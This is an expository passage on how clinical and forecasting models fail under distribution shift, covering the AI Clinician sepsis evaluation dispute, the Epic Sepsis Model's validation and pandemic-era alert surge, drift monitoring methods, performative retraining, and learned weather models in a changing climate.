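Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted method and softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took the suggested action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1 per cent. This kept every weight above zero. But if the 24 actions share the 1 per cent equally, each recorded action that differs from the suggested one makes the weight's numerator about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, so records with few disagreements still dominate the estimate.

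The value of 84.5 looks too high when converted into a death rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a survivor with a stay of 14 steps contributes about 87. The doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent that eRI recorded. The AI Clinician's value corresponds to a rate between 1 and 2 per cent, or about 5 per cent if the estimate is based mainly on stays of six steps. If that were right, better doses of two standard treatments would have prevented most deaths from sepsis, although the paper notes that attempts to develop new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. A bias towards easier cases seems a more likely explanation for much of the gap.

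### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Gottesman and colleagues published their warnings five months before the AI Clinician paper, which three of them also co-wrote. They had studied a similar policy on much the same data. They found that a policy of never treating anyone appeared to outperform all the others under one weighted estimator. The only records that match such a policy belong to patients who needed neither drug, and those patients usually survive.

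The same pattern appeared in the AI Clinician paper, where the "zero-drug" policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the team's 500 models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that the evaluation also scored the AI Clinician too highly. When a very sick patient dies despite the best possible treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

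Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the zero-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients but denied that the AI Clinician's estimate has the same fault. They argued that a policy exploiting healthy patients to get a good estimate would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a good reply to the claim that the AI Clinician learned to avoid treatment, but it doesn't show that the records matching its recommendations are representative. Even if a policy recommends plenty of drugs, the records it matches can still come from the easier cases.

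Jeter and colleagues also seem to have attributed the bias to the wrong step. They wrote that importance sampling led the AI Clinician to avoid difficult cases, but policy iteration learned from the counted transitions and didn't use those weights. The AI Clinician's developers used the weights to choose the final model, the one with the highest lower confidence bound among the 500. An evaluation error that favoured certain policies could therefore have influenced which one they chose.

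To support their transition probabilities, the researchers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. This confirms that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' treatment, but not that it can predict what would happen under another policy. The researchers also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the suggested action more than 5 per cent of the time. That may be enough to learn the immediate effect of one action, but it's very little for judging a whole course of treatment, because at 5 per cent agreement only 1 record in 400 matches the suggested actions for even two steps.

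Another argument concerned the four-hour steps, within which a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors. The averaged record then shows normal pressure together with the drug, and a model trained on it may learn to associate normal pressure with needing the drug. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

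The AI Clinician's developers had a stronger case against Jeter and colleagues' attempt to re-create their system. Jeter and colleagues used one-hour steps, their own model and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They described a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version suggested no treatment. Because the model and the patients were different, this example is weak evidence about the original AI Clinician.

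The finding that deaths were rarest when the doses given matched the policy's suggestions is also weak support. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the death rate against the gap between given and suggested doses for a learned policy, a random one and one that never treats. All three produced the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths near a gap of zero. Sicker patients get higher doses, so they die more often and their doses are far from almost any suggestion. The AI Clinician's version of the plot also averages the gaps for each patient, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counts as perfect agreement.

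Small design choices can also change the treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies matched the first one on just 26 per cent of treatment choices.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and that it needed prospective tests. Later studies examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, in only some of which the AI Clinician agreed with the original doctors. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how clinicians received recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex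 Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how AI advice changes doctors' decisions. These studies help predict whether doctors would follow the advice, but only a trial with patients can establish whether following it saves lives.

### Pessimism about untried treatments

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favored minimal treatment, which had hardly any recorded failures. Lowering the estimated value of actions that have little support in the data guards against this.

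Suppose that in one state, 200 patients received a standard dose and their average value was 60, while three patients received nothing and all survived, for an average of 100. An ordinary learner chooses no treatment because its average is higher. A pessimistic learner might subtract 100/√*n* from the average of *n* patients. The standard dose then scores 60 − 7 = 53 and no treatment scores 100 − 58 = 42, so this learner chooses the standard dose.

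Conservative Q-learning, a well-known method of this kind, doesn't need to count patients. It learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. Besides fitting *Q* to the records, it keeps the following penalty small, averaged over the recorded steps:

*α* [ log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, recorded action) ]

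The first term is close to the highest *Q* in that state, so the penalty is large when some action looks much better than what the doctors did. Training lowers that action's value unless the records contain enough good outcomes to keep it high, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

Now suppose ambulance crews start giving fluid before patients reach the hospital, and the chart doesn't record it. Patients in the same recorded state now have more fluid in their bodies, so the true value of the standard dose falls from 60 to 35. The pessimistic score for that dose is still 53. With records from 20,000 past patients instead of 200, it would be 59, which is further from 35. The penalty depends on how often doctors tried an action in the past, so it is smallest for the most common treatments, and a change in the hospital can affect those as easily as any other.

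Pessimism can also make it harder to recover from such a change. Ni and colleagues point out that if training makes a policy very unlikely to choose an action, later experience may not reveal that the action has become the better choice. They prefer policies that can still explore and correct themselves. Exploration is easier to accept in a simulator than at a bedside, where it means giving a patient a treatment of uncertain benefit.

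### One decision instead of twenty-five

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add another, vasopressin. OVISS used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, and covers 14,453 patients in four datasets. More records should match a policy that chooses only whether to start a drug than one that chooses among 25 combinations of doses.

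The design was again retrospective. The model learned from the records of 3,608 patients treated at five Californian hospitals between 2012 and 2023, according to *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. The team validated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere in the United States.

Lesnick, a clinician who reviewed the study for JournalFeed, gives the main results:

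| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time of starting, after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller effect. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) and advises caution about the larger benefit in OVISS. If 40 of every 100 patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 means about 35 deaths and a relative risk of 0.95 means 38. The trials didn't test the learned timing, so both results could be correct. But doctors decide when to start vasopressin partly by what they see at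 the bedside, and statistical adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which discusses a different observational study, concludes that the severity of shock matters more than fixed time limits.

Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. A randomised trial can at least test whether starting vasopressin earlier, as OVISS advises, is better. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes one, VASSPR, in which whole hospitals follow one strategy and later switch to the other. One strategy adds vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of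 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other waits until it reaches 0.4. This compares early with late use, although neither threshold is the OVISS policy.

### When the records span many years

The AI Clinician's training database and the records used for OVISS each cover more than a decade, and medical opinion changes over that time. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues mention a 2016 trial whose results tended to favour giving less fluid and a 2019 trial in which earlier vasopressors improved the control of shock. Doctors who act on such findings change the behaviour policy, so a database that spans many years contains decisions made under several policies.

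Suppose doctors gave a drug to 10 of 100 patients in an early period, and 8 of the 10 survived. In a later period they gave it to 50 of 100, and 30 of the 50 survived. To evaluate a policy that always gives the drug, we need to weight each treated patient by 10 in the early period and by 2 in the later one, which gives an estimated survival rate of 70 per cent. If we ignore the dates and use the overall treatment rate of 30 per cent, every treated patient has a weight of 3.3, and the estimate is 63 per cent.

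Correct weights repair only part of the problem. The 70 per cent is the right average for the two periods, but survival with the drug had fallen from 80 to 60 per cent between them, and the next patient will arrive after the later one. Chandak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, a doctoral thesis, estimates future performance instead of average past performance:

1. Divide the records into periods and use importance sampling to estimate how the new policy would have performed in each.
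2. Fit a curve to these estimates over time.
3. Extend the curve to the next period, and use that forecast as the policy's value.

Suppose a new policy's estimated values over five years are 70, 67, 64, 61 and 58, while the existing policy stays at 62. The new policy's average is 64, so it passes a test that ignores time. But extending a straight line through the five values gives a forecast of 55 for the sixth year, well below the existing policy. Ignoring a trend in this way produces what Chandak calls "false safety guarantees". Using only the latest year gives 58, which is closer to the forecast but still too high.

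Chandak's safety procedure uses one part of the data to search for a better policy and another part to test it. It measures the forecast's uncertainty by repeatedly flipping the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve at random and refitting the curve each time. The new policy replaces the old one only if it passes a test of future performance at a chosen level of confidence.

Forecasting needs much more data than averaging. In the example, the straight line gives the five years weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If each yearly estimate is equally noisy, the forecast's standard error is 2.3 times that of the plain average. The yearly estimates would also be very noisy for sepsis, because if only 25 patients match the policy, splitting them into five periods leaves five patients in each. Chandak's experiments used simulated problems, including a recommender system and diabetes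 treatment, where a researcher can generate as many episodes as needed.

The method also assumes that performance changes smoothly enough for the chosen curve to extend into the next period. A gradual move towards lower fluid doses might fit this assumption, but a new virus that fills the wards within weeks would not, because the earlier records contain no trend that leads up to it. Chandak acknowledges that in practice nobody knows the true trend and a curve can only approximate it. The basic version also assumes that the learned policy does not itself cause the changes. If doctors began to follow the policy and this altered which patients reached intensive care, the policy would be causing part of the trend. The thesis develops a separate method for that case.

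## A hospital sepsis alarm before and during the pandemic

The AI Clinician never left the research stage, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. The model comes with the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to many hospitals. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes but doesn't recommend treatments. A score at or above the hospital's chosen threshold sends an alert to a nurse or doctor.

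The original version of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item from the patient's chart by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The weights then stayed the same, so the model was a frozen policy.

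### The validation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 per cent.

Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

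At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis. It missed 67 per cent of all sepsis cases.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and it recommended a higher one for attending doctors and nurses. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUROC, which covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67 per cent of cases.

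Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is a benefit if doctors act on the alerts, but only one in every 38 patients the model flagged was such a patient.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically useful.

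### The first weeks of COVID-19

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Start of week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
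|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients. Their absence would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been only 14 per cent. The rise from 14 to 21 per cent must have another explanation, such as sicker patients or a new disease with signs similar to those of sepsis.

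Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe these alerts as spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They write that the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chairs the hospital committee that decided to switch the alerts off.

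Many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who really were in danger. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, but they point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. The virus can also cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28 per cent of hospitalisations with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals.

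But hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not have suited a patient with a virus. Nurses also had to handle 43 per cent more alerts while they were unusually busy. Switching the alarm off seems reasonable even if it ranked patients no worse than before.

### Separating the causes

The pandemic can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because the Michigan data ended in October 2019. Differences between hospitals are a more likely cause, which would make this part of the problem a coverage gap. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study by researchers from three universities, who compared the model's performance at nine hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several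 illnesses at once.

The cancelled operations caused a covariate shift, since they changed the mix of patients but the remaining types had also been in hospital before. The new disease caused concept drift, because the same fever was now less likely to indicate a bacterial infection. Shappell and colleagues found that the death rate among patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4 to 14.9 per cent between early 2020 and late 2022, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5 per cent. A model trained on the first wave to predict the risk of death would therefore soon have been out of date too.

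Another weakness, label leakage, did not come from a change in the environment. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and start antibiotics, and these orders enter the chart before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A model that uses such entries can appear to predict sepsis when it is mostly detecting the doctors' suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this leakage in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. It counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, as evidence that doctors suspected sepsis.

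| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of these hospitalisations, so an alert before treatment was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Some of the fall may reflect that less data was available early in a stay. Even so, the early alerts are the ones that could have changed treatment, since the later ones mostly went to doctors who were already acting.

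Reliance on doctors' orders also makes a model more vulnerable to change. If a hospital facing a new virus starts taking blood cultures from everyone with a fever, a model that treats a culture as a sign of sepsis will raise all these patients' scores, although their risk of bacterial sepsis has not changed.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems while the original version ran silently (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

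| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised version did better at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, so label leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than in the original. The original version used the same weights everywhere, so its wide range is further evidence that performance depends heavily on the hospital.

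The alarm would still burden staff, who at the same thresholds would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also varied from 14 to 37 between sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its cases. At Michigan, the study had to leave out 30 per cent of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, which the model needs for reliable early scores.

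Results were weaker for single predictions than for whole stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies of such alarms as too narrow, as many evaluate only one result per patient. Wong and colleagues tested both single predictions and whole stays, but their data come from the months just after each hospital introduced the revised version, so they provide little evidence of how well it will work after several years or in another pandemic. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

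### Testing inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital can check for drift by testing the model's inputs, its outputs, or the patients' subsequent outcomes.

**Tests on inputs** compare the recent distribution of each variable, such as age or temperature, with its distribution in older data. They don't require diagnoses, so they can detect changes within hours. They can catch technical faults, such as a software update that changes how the chart defines a variable, which Finlayson and colleagues list among the common causes of failure. But they miss concept drift that doesn't change the input distributions. If fevers are as common as last year but now mostly come from a virus, the distribution of temperatures looks the same. Input tests also flag harmless changes in variables that the model hardly uses.

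**Tests on outputs** track the scores or the number of alerts. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 per cent in the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, then reached 15 per cent in the week that began 14 days after it. A limit of 12 per cent would have detected the change that week, perhaps a week or two before Michigan acted on the nurses' complaints. Such a test doesn't measure whether the alerts are correct. If a hospital still got 100 alerts a day but the number of correct ones fell from 12 to 5, the test would miss the change.

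**Tests on outcomes**, which compare predictions with diagnoses, measure what matters most but are slow. Fugu's operators knew within seconds how long a video chunk had taken to arrive. A hospital that relies on billing codes has to wait until the patient goes home, and the median stay for sepsis patients in Kamran and colleagues' data was 268 hours, about 11 days.

The hospital would then need around 500 alerts to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of correct alerts from 12 to 8 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Michigan's model flagged about 22 hospitalisations a day in the 2021 validation, so collecting 500 would take about 23 days. With the wait for diagnoses, the test would take about five weeks. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts more than doubled within that time.

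The choice of measure also matters. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data to predict which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. In a replay of 2018 to 2023, its AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in training, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the increase between 2020 and 2022. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so it doesn't change if every patient's predicted risk becomes too high by the same factor. The predicted number of beds would then also be too high, which would affect a hospital that plans its staffing from that total.

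### When treatment changes the outcome

A useful alarm changes the outcomes used to test it. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged patients would have developed sepsis, and early treatment prevents 15 of those cases. The records then show only 15 correct alerts, so the alarm appears less accurate because treatment succeeded. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) explains that AUROC can fall for the same reason and describes the opposite case, in which a harmful model keeps a good score. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to die, the resulting deaths will make the predictions appear correct.

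A sepsis alarm can also help bring about the diagnosis it predicts. A common definition counts an infection as suspected only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although the rate of sepsis diagnoses didn't change noticeably when the revised version came into use.

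Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because those who remain mostly have low scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that ignoring this can produce extra false alarms about drift. They propose monitoring performance among comparable patients. This works if doctors' choice of whom to treat depends only on recorded characteristics, or if the bias from unrecorded ones stays constant over time. The second condition may fail when doctors gradually trust the alarm more. If they eventually treat almost everyone it flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain for checking whether the model has deteriorated.

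### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one independent test each week has a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests 20 inputs every day, it should expect about one false alarm a day. The staff who monitor the model may then ignore its warnings, as nurses do when they get too many sepsis alerts.

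The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each uses a level of about 0.1 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 per cent. The stricter level also makes each test less sensitive, so the fall in correct alerts from 12 to 8 per cent, which a single test on 500 alerts would usually detect at the 5 per cent level, would be missed in most weeks.

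A cumulative sum chart uses the data more efficiently by adding up small deviations over time. For the share of patients with an alert, one version is

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *share*ₜ − 10)

with a warning when *C* exceeds 5. Before the pandemic the share never reached 10 per cent, so *C* stayed at 0. In the two weeks that began 7 and 14 days after the first case, the exact shares were 10.6 and 15.2, which bring *C* to 0.6 and then 5.8. The chart would have given its warning in the second of those weeks. It is easy to choose good limits with hindsight, though. In practice the designer has to decide how long the chart should usually run without a false alarm and accept slower detection in return.

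### Intervals that widen after a miss

Another approach is to estimate the uncertainty of each forecast and adjust that estimate as errors come in. Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital forecasts each day how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow and wants its intervals to miss only 10 per cent of the time. It takes 99 past days that it didn't use for training and ranks the sizes of the forecast errors on those days from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 8 beds, a forecast of 40 becomes an interval from 32 to 48.

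The next day's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the old ones, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error. This requires the days to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. In a pandemic, the new errors are systematically larger and the guarantee no longer holds.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove this requirement by adjusting the level after each outcome:

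next level = current level + step size × (target error rate − *m*)

where *m* is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. The level is the error rate for which the method builds its next interval, so a lower level means a wider one. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, three days might go as follows:

| Day | Level | Forecast | Interval | Beds needed | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
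| 1 | 0.100 | 40 | 32–48 | 52 (miss) | 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 42 | 31–53 | 57 (miss) | 0.055 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 43 | 26–60 | 55 (hit) | 0.010 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.015 |

For simplicity, the example keeps the same 99 past errors, of which the 94th is 11 beds and the largest is 17. A miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss, and the level stays steady only if the intervals miss one time in ten.

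If the level falls below zero, the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so the level rises again. Similarly, a level above 1 produces an empty interval and a certain miss. Because the level always stays close to the range from 0 to 1, the number of misses can't drift far from its target. After *T* forecasts with step size *η*, starting level *α*₁ and target *α*,

| share of misses − *α* | ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *η*) / (*Tη*)

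This bound holds for any sequence of data, however the environment changes. In the example the right-hand side is 19/*T*, so after 1,000 days the share of misses must lie within 1.9 percentage points of 10 per cent. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which gives steadier intervals but a looser bound of 181/*T*. That allows a deviation of 18 points after 1,000 days, although the actual deviation is usually much smaller. They tested the method on daily forecasts of stock market volatility, and its coverage stayed near 90 per cent through the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed-level intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed badly.

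*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one, because it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream of data. It doesn't ensure 90 per cent coverage for a given patient or in a given week. If one patient in ten has COVID-19, the method could miss every one of them, cover everyone else and still meet its target. With a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.10, it could also miss on 23 days in a row before the interval became infinitely wide. The guarantee also doesn't require the intervals to be useful, since an infinite interval counts as a success.

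The method can adjust only after the true outcome is known, so it suits a bed forecast better than a sepsis alarm. Sepsis diagnoses arrive days after the prediction, and treatment in the meantime may have changed them. A cautious prediction for a single patient would also often include both possible outcomes, sepsis and no sepsis, which would not help the nurse decide what to do.

### Retraining on records that the alarm has changed

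Once a hospital detects drift, it might retrain the model on recent records, but those records include the effects of the old model. Suppose 1,000 patients have a certain combination of signs, and 300 of them would develop sepsis without an alarm. The model flags them all, doctors treat them early, and only 100 develop sepsis. A new model trained on these records estimates their risk at 10 per cent. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20 per cent, the new model does not flag these patients, the early treatment stops and the number of cases returns to 300. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this procedure "naive model replacement". It is one form of performative prediction.

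In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the problem using intensive care data and models that predict death and acute kidney injury. They found that using such models could impair both their own performance and that of other models (summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). Other models are affected because they learn from the same charts. For example, if a kidney injury alarm leads doctors to protect some patients' kidneys, the link between early kidney readings and death also changes. The simulation shows that the damage is possible, but not how large it is in real hospitals.

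Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of which patients a model's predictions have affected, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* Those who retrain the model can then at least try to correct for its influence. A more direct remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom doctors don't see the score. Their records show what happens without the alarm, which *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) considers necessary for a safe update. However, these patients lose whatever benefit the alarm provides. They lose the most when the alarm is good, which is also when it distorts the records most.

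A mild form of this problem may already have affected the revised Epic model. All four health systems in the 2026 validation had used the original version's alerts before they trained the new one on their historical records. If those records came from the years when the alerts were active, they include whatever the alerts led doctors to do. The effect was probably small, since at Michigan the original version could hardly identify sepsis before doctors had begun to act. The revised version warns earlier and more accurately, so a later model will be harder to train on records made while it is in use.

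## Weather forecasting models and events outside the record

Unlike a hospital's sepsis alarm, a weather forecast doesn't alter the data that later models learn from, because it has no effect on the weather. Forecasters also have decades of detailed global data and find out within days how accurate each forecast was. But those data describe the past climate, and the atmosphere is getting warmer. Some of the storms and heatwaves that would do the most damage are also missing from the record.

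Weather models predict the weather but don't make decisions. Weather services turn the predictions into warnings, which officials use to decide, for example, whether to evacuate a coast.

### How a network learns the weather

Traditional forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a leading physics-based model. It produces a single high-resolution forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions.

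Learned models replace the equations with a neural network. They train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running a physics-based model and repeatedly correcting it towards observations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather trained on data from 1979 to 2017, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. Similar reconstructions of past winds can also be used to train a controller, such as one that steers balloons.

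FourCastNet calculates the weather six hours ahead:

*x*(*t* + 6 hours) = *M*(*x*(*t*), *θ*)

Here *x* is the state of the atmosphere, *M* the network and *θ* its weights. Training adjusts *θ* to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and ERA5. For a five-day forecast, the network runs 20 times, with each output used as the next input, so early errors carry over into later steps. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather work in much the same way.

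Weather services and companies now run such models every day, including ECMWF's AIFS and Google's WeatherNext 2. Developers usually train the operational versions further on ECMWF's recent analyses, which are its best estimates of the weather at a given time. Each forecast also starts from such an analysis, so learned models still depend on the physics-based system that produces the analyses.

Because warming does not change the laws of physics, a warmer climate would be a pure covariate shift for a model whose input described the atmosphere, oceans and ice completely. Hot states would become more common, but each would still develop as before. Real inputs are incomplete. If sea ice has melted and the input doesn't include ice, the same input now leads to different weather, and the model faces concept drift.

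### Forecasts for a colder and a warmer world

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran three learned models from every day of three different years. The year 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023. The weather for 2049, about 1.5 K warmer than 2023, came from a physics-based climate simulation. The models' typical errors in 2049 were about as large as in 2023, and their forecasts for 1955 were somewhat worse but still skilful. Their global mean temperature drifted, however:

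| Drift over ten days | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K | about 0 | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

AIFS drifted towards the climate of its training years from both colder and warmer starts. GraphCast's average drift in 2049 was zero because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. Pangu-Weather cools by 0.3 K in any climate, so the warmer start can explain only about 0.4 K of its drift in 2049. All three models cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice and the models had no information about the loss.

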